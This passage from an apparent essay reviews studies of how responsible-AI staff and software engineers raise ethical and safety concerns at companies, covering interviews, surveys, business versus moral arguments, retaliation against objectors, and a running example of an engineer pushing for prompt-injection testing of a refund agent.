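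Late in a project, teams can make only shallow fixes. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. The people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed called such measures band-aids, because they hide a symptom and leave its cause in the data or the model. One participant had learned to suggest only fixes that a team could apply at the end, since teams would not act on more ambitious advice, such as collecting new data. This is sensible for any one product, but it means that the team never hears what a proper fix would involve.

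The second barrier is the company's performance metrics. An intern at a firm that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence that the firm would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong. The case for a product is easy to quantify, for example as a 20% contribution to the team's main goal by the end of the quarter. Successful safety work is hard to demonstrate, because the company can't count the harms it prevented.

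Engineers who tried fairness tools often asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but there was no agreed answer. Staff could spend a long time looking for one when they might have been fixing problems.

Some responsible-AI staff don't want the final say. The scientist whose findings weren't going to matter was frustrated when product teams cut corners, but still thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several others saw their job as supplying accurate information. That view is defensible, but if nobody has the job of acting on the information, the problems they report will probably stay in the product.

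Work on generative AI seems to follow the same pattern. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is about red teaming, another name for adversarial testing. The study covers 17 people in China, five of them university researchers, so it is only partly about company staff. Testing often happened after the product was finished and just before release. At one social media platform, a team of four checked an AI system that wrote comments under users' posts. Each member had an assigned list of keywords, and the team's discussions never went beyond those lists.

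Another participant worked for an outside testing firm and produced fake reports of weather disasters, with entertaining details added. Managers first thought the material might make good publicity for the product, but then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The participant believed the managers wanted the defenders to win. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a company can want its product tested without wanting the results.

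In several of these organisations, the people who attacked a system also helped to repair it. An engineer at a fashion company described a team that divided up the simulated attacks each day, then worked out where and how to fix the problems. Ren and colleagues treat this mainly as a blurring of two traditional roles. It may also be an advantage, because an engineer who tests her own product can often change the code the same afternoon, while a separate safety team has to persuade someone else to do it.

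To measure the gap between detecting bias and fixing it, Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves a proposed change even though it pushes a bias measure past its limit. If the company approves nine out of ten such changes, the limit has little effect. The data should already exist wherever the measure is part of the testing platform, and an engineer could keep the same count for failed prompt-injection tests.

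### Executive sponsors, reorganisations and layoffs

When staff did change a product, a senior person had often backed them. Individual executives gave responsible-AI teams money and staff, and some sided with the teams when a fix conflicted with what the product's leaders wanted. Without such a sponsor, staff had little bargaining power. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of someone's launch.

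Other managers may hardly know that the team exists. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their firm. Of the six who replied, only one had. The researchers also interviewed a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

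Sponsors can appear by luck. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said that an academic conference on fairness in computing had inspired their chief executive. But executives may hold back for fear of setting a standard that others will hold them to later, or because an earlier effort brought no benefit. An engineer can do little to turn an executive into a sponsor, but she can find out which one already cares and have a specific request ready.

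Ali and colleagues describe reorganisations as a third barrier. Technology companies often rearrange their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months. The intern couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried, and risked repeating it. These changes are probably worse for responsible-AI staff than for most employees, because their influence depends so much on personal relationships. For example, a new product manager may carry out the launch plan without keeping the previous manager's promise to fix something afterwards.

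Layoffs can end the work. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before the study or after taking part. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work. In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, interviewees said that resources for responsible AI rose and fell with how well the business was doing. When money is tight, product teams that used to cooperate may also decide they can no longer spare the time.

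Layoffs at one company can help staff at another. Seven of the 16 participants in that study mentioned firms that had mistreated or got rid of their responsible-AI teams, and said the publicity gave their own companies a reason to look different. The effect may be superficial, because there is no agreed standard for responsible AI and a company can advertise its commitment without doing much.

Since then, companies seem to have created more permanent positions. Deng and colleagues report some improvement in staffing in studies from 2024 and 2025, but participants still described large gaps between responsible-AI teams and core development, and burnout remained common. None of the studies discussed here tracked whether a practice continued after its team left. A test that runs automatically on every change should stay in use for a while after its author leaves, but a review that depends on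 one respected person probably won't continue without them.

### The risk to the person who speaks up

If no process requires a company to deal with a problem, somebody has to choose to raise it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes this as the individualisation of risk. Companies judge employees on launches and business metrics, so a person who slows a launch may damage her own prospects and her colleagues'. One participant started the ethics work at a company but left because finding a serious problem close to a launch would have meant becoming a whistleblower with no protection. Staff often had to tell a team to stop a launch without being senior enough to make that decision.

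The pressure was heavier for people from marginalised groups. Some felt they had to speak up because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and then met hostility in a male-dominated field. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020, as a warning. These are mostly accounts of risks people feared or felt, and the interviews don't measure how often retaliation follows an objection.

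Specialists also have fewer teams to move to. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues pointed out that an engineer who falls out with a manager can usually change teams, but a company often has only one responsible-AI team. A rank-and-file engineer can move more easily, but safety work may not count as part of her job. In the 2019 interviews by Rakova and colleagues, many of the volunteers on one team had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. A rank-and-file engineer would be wise to get a safety task into her written goals before spending months on it.

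### Does the business case narrow safety?

Staff with little authority have to appeal to something the company already cares about. Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that could persuade a product team: the law requires the change, users will get a better product, or there is a public crisis to contain. The legal argument was the strongest. One participant said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives.

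The authors call the result minimum viable ethics, after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. A company practising minimum viable ethics does very little safety work beyond what satisfies regulators and customers or keeps it out of a scandal. One product manager said there is virtually no way to get a problem fixed if it carries no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results.

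Participants in Wang and colleagues' study described a wider set of motives, including the company's culture, its financial position and how easy a measure is to carry out. But all 16 mentioned fear of bad publicity. Some kept lists of other companies' public failures to show to managers. That fear can backfire. One company was doing responsible-AI work but avoided anything visible in case journalists criticised it as inadequate.

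Critics of business framing can point to harms that it leaves out. Work on problems that affect few users is hard to justify, since product teams want to improve metrics for the whole product. An engineer at a social media company couldn't interest the responsible team in promoting local civic content because so little of it existed. Legal compliance can also crowd out other work. One team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company shifted it to compliance, and a participant thought the team was now serving the business rather than users.

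Justifying safety work by its benefit to the company can also distort the remedy. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues persuaded a team that wanted more data to make its system more transparent, arguing that users would then talk more and hand over more data. Those users may understand the system better, but they also give up more privacy. Blocking certain words about identity protects a company from embarrassing output, but it can also erase mention of the groups those words describe. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in many studies thought arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

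But without the business case, there may be no change at all. Many staff use business language deliberately. One who worked with several product teams very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product, because everyone could agree on that. If the product manager quoted above is right, the company has no incentive to fix unprofitable harms, whatever words staff use. If staff then stopped making the business case, those harms would remain and the fixes that do happen would be lost. Not all staff see the business case as a compromise. Many thought that a model that works badly for some users is a worse model, and one found that fairness improvements didn't reduce accuracy in practice, though teams often feared they would.

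This is a good argument for making a business case when there is one, but a weaker argument for relying only on that. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed said that appeals to colleagues' morals often worked, and others did best by combining numbers with the story of what happened to a user. Responsible-AI staff also narrow their requests in advance because they expect a refusal, so nobody knows how many of the requests they never made would have succeeded.

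Product teams gave staff more freedom during crises such as elections and periods of unrest, and one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content grew into a permanent project. Work that has no business case today may therefore be worth preparing for a future crisis, if it doesn't take too long.

Suppose the refund agent rejects valid claims more often when customers write in poor English. Each rejection saves the shop money, so neither the shop nor the software firm has much reason to look for the problem. The engineer could compare rejection rates by language, record what she finds and build a fix ready to switch on. She should then ask the company's lawyers whether the difference could lead to a discrimination claim. If it could, she has the strongest argument described in these interviews. Otherwise, she can still show the product manager the rejected claims and have the fix ready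 if a journalist notices the pattern.

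## Surveys and interviews of ordinary engineers

Researchers have also studied engineers whose jobs don't include safety work. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and let them decide what counted as ethical. The researchers collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The study covers all kinds of software, but most interviewees were building "smart" systems of some sort. Of the 108 respondents who gave their employer's size, 73 worked at organisations with fewer than 1,000 people, and only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time. The participants' workplaces have more in common with the maker of the refund agent than with a frontier developer.

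The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An essay there, *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022), encouraged engineers to ask how people might use the systems they build, and to find another job if nobody addressed their concerns. It ended with an invitation to a survey about developers' ethical concerns. Readers who got that far probably cared more about ethics than most developers do. The study is therefore useful evidence about what happens when engineers object, but it can't show how many of them do.

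### Small objections and large ones

The most common concerns were military uses of the software (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). An objection's chance of success depended heavily on how much of the business it challenged.

When an engineer found a bug in simulations of construction cranes, the company was eager to investigate because there had been several high-profile crane accidents. It traced the problem to a data entry error.

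A deliberate feature is harder to challenge because somebody asked for it. One consultant had to write software that rounded the GPS coordinates of houses when checking whether their owners could get flood insurance. Rounding could put a house on the wrong side of a boundary, so he suggested a third answer besides yes and no, so that someone would check the doubtful cases. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

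He had a reason to care because he had lost belongings in a flood, but that experience gave him no influence over the client. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that AI ethics work gives numbers so much authority that it pushes this kind of experience aside. He might have been more persuasive with a count of the houses that rounding would misclassify, though perhaps not with this client.

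Some objections are to a company's whole business, which leaves an engineer no particular flaw to fix. One engineer who prevented fraud at a payday lender had no complaint about his own task but thought the company's whole business was wrong. He saw no point in telling the founders because he thought they would just let him leave.

The refund cap and the prompt-injection test are at the easy end of this range. If the engineer thought no AI agent should decide refunds at all, she would be in much the same position as the man at the payday lender.

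### What they did about it

Many engineers began by proposing a technical fix. One engineer's boss wanted a workplace app to show where staff were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching the tracking off whenever someone left the work site. The boss agreed that constant tracking was wrong but rejected the fix as too much work.

Others appealed to the company's interests. One researcher, who was worried about surveillance, persuaded his team to drop facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, in favour of verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. He pointed out that the team was understaffed and verification was easier to build.

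A few engineers issued ultimatums. One who worked on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

Some engineers resisted without telling anyone. One developer who had to get messages past spam filters deliberately built something that worked badly, and another only pretended to finish a task. This may slow a harmful feature, but managers never learn that anyone objected and can easily give the work to somebody else.

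Resigning or refusing work had mixed results. One respondent turned down a contract, and the company hired another developer. The contractor with the tracking app resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. Another interviewee, who had been the only competent developer on a project, doubted it could launch after they left. These cases fit Hirschman's argument that exit matters most when the person leaving is hard to replace.

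Widder and colleagues asked each respondent how their concern was resolved, but reported examples rather than a success rate. In the clearest successes, the engineer either made a narrow request or had unusual leverage.

### How often managers listen

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring a rate in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, a survey of 217 software practitioners recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Just over a third were developers, and the rest included data scientists, testers and project managers. Of the 217, 57% said their employer's software raised at least some ethical issues. Slightly fewer people answered whether their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical, and 38% of them said it had.

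The researchers then asked those who had noticed ethical issues what happened next:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt that the employer valued their opinions on these issues | 61% |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 25% |
| Rarely or never gave their views to senior colleagues | 19% |
| Said their views rarely or never influenced the final product | 27% |

These findings are more hopeful than those in *It's about power*, perhaps partly because many respondents described everyday problems, such as poor accessibility or careless data collection, that a company can fix without changing its business. They also judged their own influence, and nobody checked whether the products had changed.

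People who spoke to senior colleagues more often also reported more influence (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). Speaking up may increase their influence, or they may speak up mainly where managers already listen. Olson and colleagues suggest a loop in which employees who find that managers ignore them stop speaking up.

The survey offers only indirect evidence on whether engineers know where to take a concern. About 45% said their employer had definitely discussed ethical issues when they joined, and 14% said it definitely had not. But the researchers didn't ask whether the company had a formal channel, such as a hotline or a review board, or whether anyone trusted it. A company can discuss ethics with new employees without telling them who can delay a launch, so engineers would do well to find that out before they need a delay. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025)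 interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They concluded that companies rarely turn ethical guidelines into procedures for daily work.

A third survey, *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), covered 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked how they would respond to pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that someone could use to watch citizens, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter further.

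The 74% may include developers who would object first and then comply, because one of the possible answers was to do it "without significant objection". The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of developers don't care. The sample wasn't random, and answers to a hypothetical question don't reliably predict behaviour. People may also overstate their courage, in which case 26% is too high. The safest conclusion is that an engineer who waits for colleagues to refuse will probably wait a long time, even though many of them may privately share her doubts.

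### Money, visas and reputation

The engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed often said their choices depended on what they could afford. Savings, a lack of dependants and parents who could help made it easier to object. One person could go without the pay because of life insurance money from a father's death. Others mentioned children, medical conditions and high prices as constraints.

Immigrants can lose much more. An interviewee described Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay to a job. If they lose that job, they must quickly find another or leave the country, so they take whatever is available.

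In the earlier made-up example of an engineer who asks for a launch delay, suppose that losing her job would cost her $200,000 instead of $50,000 because she would also have to leave the country. Her expected cost of objecting alone would rise from $1,100 to $4,100, against a benefit of $500. As one of ten signatories, her expected cost would be $1,100, still below the $2,000 benefit of a joint request. A visa holder therefore has more to gain from objecting jointly than her colleagues do, and someone with a secure right to stay is better placed to speak first.

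Senior engineers found it easier than junior ones to move to another project, partly because they had more projects to choose from. One company let anyone decline work on military software, which gave junior staff the same option.

Some interviewees feared for their reputation. A director told one in the aid sector that he couldn't fire them because of their contract, but that the sector was small and their career in it was nearly over. Others worried about bad references or about colleagues judging them. Some found it harder to confront a boss they liked, so a friendly workplace didn't always help. One man said that working remotely made it easier to press his concerns because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

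Objecting was also hard on people's health. Several interviewees described anxiety or depression, and one was so upset about a task that he vomited in the car park before work. Almost nobody mentioned a union, but another interviewee searched the staff directory for people with similar concerns and started a reading group, which helped with the isolation.

These interviews date from a time when software jobs were plentiful. Widder's 2022 essay assumed that engineers could change employer with little or no gap in pay. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, said developers now worry about whether they could get another job. If Duca is right, a threat to leave has become less convincing, and asking for a different project may be the safer first step. Rob Howard, who runs an AI education company, told IT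 Brew that many organisations will agree to such a request. Changing projects protects the engineer's conscience but does not change the product.

### Who gets heard

Olson and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to feel that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues, and that Black respondents were more likely to feel this than white respondents. Black respondents also reported more influence on the final product. These findings contrast with accounts from responsible-AI staff from marginalised groups, which might suggest that women and Black practitioners have the hardest time.

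The paper gives test statistics but not the size of these gaps. A rough conversion gives correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, which researchers usually consider moderate.

But the comparison is mostly between countries. The two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries (62 people) and Black women from poorer ones (61), and 72 respondents came from South Africa. Race and country of residence overlapped so closely that the survey can't separate their effects. Women from richer and poorer countries also gave significantly different answers about their influence on the product, which suggests that location matters. Olson and colleagues point to South African corporate governance, which gives employees and communities more standing, and to Ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. The survey gives very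 little reason to think that a Black woman at a software company in California would find it easier to be heard than her white male colleague.

*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews at two technology companies that show how the disadvantage can work. One woman said she had been told she was "too negative at work" and had started to save her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another woman, who had no engineering background, said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one mistaken. A participant noticed that a young colleague who had recently joined hardly spoke. None of these people had been formally punished, but their companies heard fewer objections.

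### What people say in a game

*Power and Play* is mainly about the "license to critique", meaning how free people feel to raise ethical problems with their team. Companies rarely let outsiders watch such discussions, so the researchers asked existing teams to play a card game. Sixteen people took part, in three company teams and one group of activists.

In the game, called *What Could Go Wrong?*, one card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. The players add cards that name a type of user, such as a blind user, or an event, such as random crashes, and discuss what might happen. Each team played for 90 minutes. The researchers then held individual interviews with all but one of the players about how the game compared with discussions at work.

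At work, people kept to what their team considered in scope, which in practice meant problems that a technical change to the current product could solve before the deadline. When someone at one company raised the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting, colleagues replied that they had instructions to use them. Several people were careful about what they said in front of managers, although members of the one team that played alongside its manager said they felt free to speak.

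The game loosened these limits. A card about random crashes prompted one man to tell his colleagues that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it to them before, though they worked on physical systems together and often discussed safety.

Participants seem to have spoken freely only because nothing was at stake. One had seen people in earlier ethics training speak openly about hypothetical products, then become defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own. From the interviews, Widder and colleagues concluded that games are unlikely to change products directly, but they did not track the teams' products afterwards, so they could have missed some effects. Only two of the 12 company participants had the title of engineer, and several already worked on ethics, so a typical product team might be more guarded.

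Players did learn which colleagues shared their concerns. The game also gave them some idea of one another's thresholds, Granovetter's term for how many others must act before a person joins in. An engineer would want to know this before circulating a petition. An hour of the game could also produce attacks on the refund agent that nobody had thought of, but the engineer would still need someone to agree, before the meeting ends, to turn the best ones into tests.

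### Start-ups and small firms

Engineers seem to have a better chance of being heard at small firms. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and small companies. They concluded that individual staff there generally have more power to make decisions, but fewer resources and weaker procedures for finding bias. However, nearly all the interviewees were executives, managers or investors, who may overestimate how much say staff have.

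Lack of money ruled out some ordinary precautions. One start-up that trained a model on videos of dogs could afford only one training attempt, whereas a larger company could train the model several times and keep the best version. Adding new data could make performance drop unpredictably, so the start-up put off adding videos of more varied dogs until users needed them. This kept the product stable, but any bias in the model lasted longer.

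Several firms relied on their users to catch the model's mistakes. An executive at a medical start-up called errors low risk because a patient might only need a $300 procedure instead of a $50 or $60 one. Hopkins and Booth observe that the patient might not consider this low risk, and that people often defer to a model even when they would do better without it.

Investors and customers add a different pressure. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American start-ups. One interviewee said that outsiders wanted to see an accuracy of at least 90%, whatever it measured. If the right answer was among the model's first three guesses less than 90% of the time, the company could count the first five guesses instead, which would raise the number without improving the model. Another company tested its model on realistic,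 varied data and looked worse than competitors that used easier data.

Many of these start-ups worked more carefully in private than their marketing suggested. Decoupling usually runs the other way, with practice less rigorous than the public message. An engineer at such a company can test honestly but may have trouble getting the results to customers.

Both studies predate the spread of rented language models, which now often let small firms avoid training costs. The commercial pressure has probably changed less. In Olson and colleagues' survey, 25 respondents had employers who put investors' expectations first, and 14 of them said this interfered with attention to ethics. Of the 22 whose employers put deadlines first, 14 said the same about deadlines. In Miklian and Hoelscher's Bay Area survey, 38% of developers at small start-ups thought their product was harming society on balance, compared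 with 11% at large firms. The start-up figure represents only about two dozen people, and staff at large firms may be less willing to admit harm.

Founders can resist the pressure. One start-up refused client requests it was uncomfortable with and looked for investors with similar values. Others raised money from the public so investors would have less control. The engineer's influence therefore depends a great deal on the founder. At a 12-person version of the refund company, she could ask for the cap over lunch and have it running that afternoon. If the founder refused, she would have nobody else to appeal to and no other team to join.

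## Experiments on speaking up and on ethics tools

When a founder agrees over lunch to an engineer's refund cap, the engineer may have argued well, or the founder may already have been worried about fraud. Interviews and surveys can't separate these explanations, but an experiment can, because the researcher decides at random who hears which argument or gets which tool. Such studies are rare in this field. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 papers. The experiments on ethics tools used programmers, but those on speaking up come from management research, and their participants included students and people from many other kinds of work.

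### Codes, datasheets and reminders

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 experienced American developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each of 11 scenarios on subjects such as user data and honesty to customers, participants then chose one of two actions or "unsure".

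The code of ethics made no significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within the legal limit only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Yet 100 of the 105 had said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

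This result doesn't show that codes are useless. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text adds to a general statement. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points would usually not have been statistically significant. An employer's own policy may also work better than a professional body's code, because a manager can enforce it. This would fit the survey in which product managers at companies with a generative AI policy did far more adversarial testing, though the survey can't prove it.

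News stories may influence decisions more than codes of ethics do. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign who knew about the case, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, opening a design session with the story of a company that lost money to a manipulated agent takes little effort. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly uses "sticky stories" to engage people who don't already champion responsible AI.

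Other tools are meant to help engineers notice a problem. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students. Each was given a fictional jewellery chain's plan to recognise repeat thieves on its security cameras and detect suspicious behaviour. The training data was 171 photographs, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Everyone thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning how to proceed.

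Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. The datasheet also stated that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male, which gave participants part of the answer. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

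After the task, Boyd interviewed the participants and eventually asked directly about ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one. The only participant who never did had a datasheet but hadn't read it. A direct question may therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with less effort. Boyd suspects that people would learn to answer "no" to a question asked at every meeting, and suggests asking it at irregular intervals. On the refund team, the question might be "How could a stranger get this agent to pay them?"

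Participants who noticed the imbalance in the photographs disagreed about how to fix it. Several wanted to collect more data, and one looked for ways to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs. Four participants, all of whom had a datasheet, considered replacing the whole dataset.

Unlike Boyd, who recorded what people said about a task, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) examined what people built. In *Biased Programmers?*, about 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in maths. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, their training data, and whether they received technical advice or reminders about bias. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. Better data helped directly, but about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The researchers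 found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

A company therefore can't count on a diverse team to keep bias out of a product if the data is poor. The finding about effort may also apply to other safety work. If it does, giving colleagues a good starter set of hostile messages could achieve more than telling them that prompt-injection testing matters.

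### How managers treat people who challenge them

An engineer who asks for a delay is questioning a plan her manager has already accepted. In three studies, *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared this kind of challenging voice, which aims to change accepted practice, with supportive voice, which defends it. In the first study, which covered 281 restaurants, managers gave better performance ratings to employees who spoke up supportively and worse ones to those who challenged, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Upward Communication*. People who are bad at their jobs may complain more, which could explain the lower ratings.

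The second study addresses this problem by using a fictional employee. Forty-five business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department at a chain of bookshops. As before, team members who challenged got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

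Burris has also found that women are penalized more for speaking up. ExpertFile's *Ethan Burris* describes a bookshop exercise in which one randomly chosen team member learned that the stock system was flawed and received data about a better one. When women argued for the change, team leaders thought them less loyal and were less likely to act on the suggestion. This is another reason to doubt that women generally find it easier to be heard, a conclusion that the survey by Olson and colleagues might suggest.

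Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study in which employees who felt close to their leaders were no more likely to raise objections about risk, and the leaders were no more receptive to those objections. Responsible-AI staff put a lot of work into getting to know product teams. The study suggests that this may not have made their objections more welcome, though it may still have helped them learn which launches were coming.

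NC State's *Why do leaders like bootlickers* (2025) describes a field study and a scenario experiment on how leaders respond when employees speak up. The results mostly supported the researchers' predictions that leaders would feel threatened by challengers and give them less power, but would feel less threatened by challengers who also helped them with their work. An engineer who has just helped her manager fix a demonstration is probably in a better position to ask for two more days of testing.

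Speaking before anyone asks may also earn more credit. Maryland Smith (2022) reports a field study and an experiment with nearly 1,000 professionals in the United States and India. The more managers asked for input, the less they rewarded employees for giving it. Companies that invite concerns during a release review should not assume that managers will appreciate those who raise them.

If the company already promises customers "appropriate adversarial testing", the engineer can present her prompt-injection test as a way to keep that promise. Burris did not study this approach, but it should sound more like support than like a challenge to the launch plan. It won't help when the policy itself needs to change.

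### Moral and business arguments

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) found that moral language is often more effective than putting a moral concern in financial terms, which is the usual advice. They ran several surveys and an experiment with written scenarios. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes two of the surveys. In one, 141 working adults recalled raising a social issue with a superior. In the other, which had 176 participants, employees reported the arguments they had used and managers judged how well those arguments had worked. Moral language did best when the issue fitted the company's own values and goals, and did poorly when it didn't. According to Michigan Ross, the researchers' explanation is that managers anticipate feeling guilty if they do nothing.

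Surprisingly, the business case had no effect across five studies, according to Mayer's (2016) presentation of an earlier version of the work. The experiment can establish cause, but only for decisions on paper. The surveys can't, since employees may save moral language for managers they already know to be sympathetic.

These results seem to conflict with the experience of responsible-AI staff, who relied mainly on legal and business arguments. Part of the conflict probably arises because the requests were different. The social issues in the surveys included local charity, disaster relief and discrimination at work. Supporting a charity rarely delays anything, but a safety fix can postpone the launch that the product manager's bonus depends on.

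Business language also differs from business facts. A manager who hears from a lawyer that a feature is illegal, or sees an estimate of fraud losses, learns about a cost the company really faces. Calling a charity drive "good for the brand" gives the manager almost no new information, so it isn't surprising that such language has little effect. The research by Mayer and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to invent a flimsy number, but only a weak reason to leave out one that is well supported. Staff who succeeded with a business argument also couldn't know whether a moral one would have worked.

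The importance of fit is encouraging for engineers at ordinary firms. Rice Business gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which is easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill or an IT company. A firm that makes customer-service software may well tell shops that it will look after their money and treat their customers fairly, and an engineer there could appeal to those claims. Similarly, if a hiring tool is unfair and profitable but its maker advertises it as fair, an engineer could appeal to that claim even when she has no commercial argument.

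Moral reasons may also help an executive explain a delay they have already agreed to. *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support* found in experiments that leaders won more support for policies when they gave moral reasons than when they gave practical ones, because people thought better of the leaders' character.

### Who gets punished for objecting

People who persuade a manager with an argument can still face retaliation for making it. *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?* (Kundro and Rothbard, 2023) reports four studies of retaliation, one of which used existing data on 33,715 people. Kundro and Rothbard found that seniority protects men who raise moral objections better than it protects women. They attribute this to people seeing the women as lacking self-control.

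Their fourth study, which Rothbard describes in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, tested a remedy. Participants collected ideas, with permission to use the internet, and then discussed them online with teammates. One teammate, called Kevin or Kate and described as having either high or average power, was artificial. Kevin or Kate said that using the internet could lead to plagiarism, that this was a serious moral issue, and that they couldn't complete the task. In a second version, they also explained that it could hurt the platform and the people working on it. The researchers then counted the replies that scolded or insulted the objector, such as "You are a petulant little child."

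The added explanation reduced retaliation against both men and women. Only powerful men could leave it out and just say that the task was wrong. Women were as likely as men to punish powerful women. Wharton@Work's *Be Heard* (2023) lists phrases that use this organisational frame, such as "it might come back to hurt the company".

It would be easy to read this as a victory for the business case, but in both versions the speaker called the problem moral. The experiment compared a bare moral objection with a moral objection plus a reason to think that the group was at risk. The second message was also longer and explained more, which may account for some of the effect. Together with the research on fit, the result supports keeping the moral point and connecting it to the company. The refund engineer might say:

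> "We tell shops that their money is safe with us. If a customer can trick this agent, a shop could lose thousands and blame us. I don't think it would be right to launch before we've tested for that."

Who raises the objection may also matter. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are do-gooders treated badly?*, argued that people expect those with formal authority to object to questionable practices and expect everyone else to comply. In their last study, participants saw unethical behaviour during a virtual team task, so the researchers could observe how people treated an objector as well as how they said they would. A junior engineer could reasonably ask a senior colleague to raise the concern. But Kundro and Rothbard's results suggest that rank protects women less than men, so a senior woman should still explain the risk to the company.

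### From the laboratory to a launch

The evidence that managers mark down people who challenge them probably carries over best to commercial AI companies. The restaurant study found this pattern in real managers' performance ratings but couldn't establish cause. The experiments, which could establish cause but used invented situations, produced the same result. The restaurants were also ordinary businesses, so the finding doesn't depend on an employer having a safety mission.

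The size of the penalty in a software company is harder to estimate. Participants could insult Kevin or Kate without having to meet them again, so they may have been ruder than a colleague would be. But they also lost nothing if the objection succeeded, whereas a product manager might lose a promotion. Rude messages are also a poor predictor of dismissal. The comparison between the two wordings seems more likely to apply in a company than the amount of retaliation does.

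Another gap is that Kevin and Kate objected only once. An engineer who raises prompt injection before every launch may become as predictable as Hirschman's tame dissenters. Colleagues could get used to hearing that something "might come back to hurt the company", especially if no harm follows.

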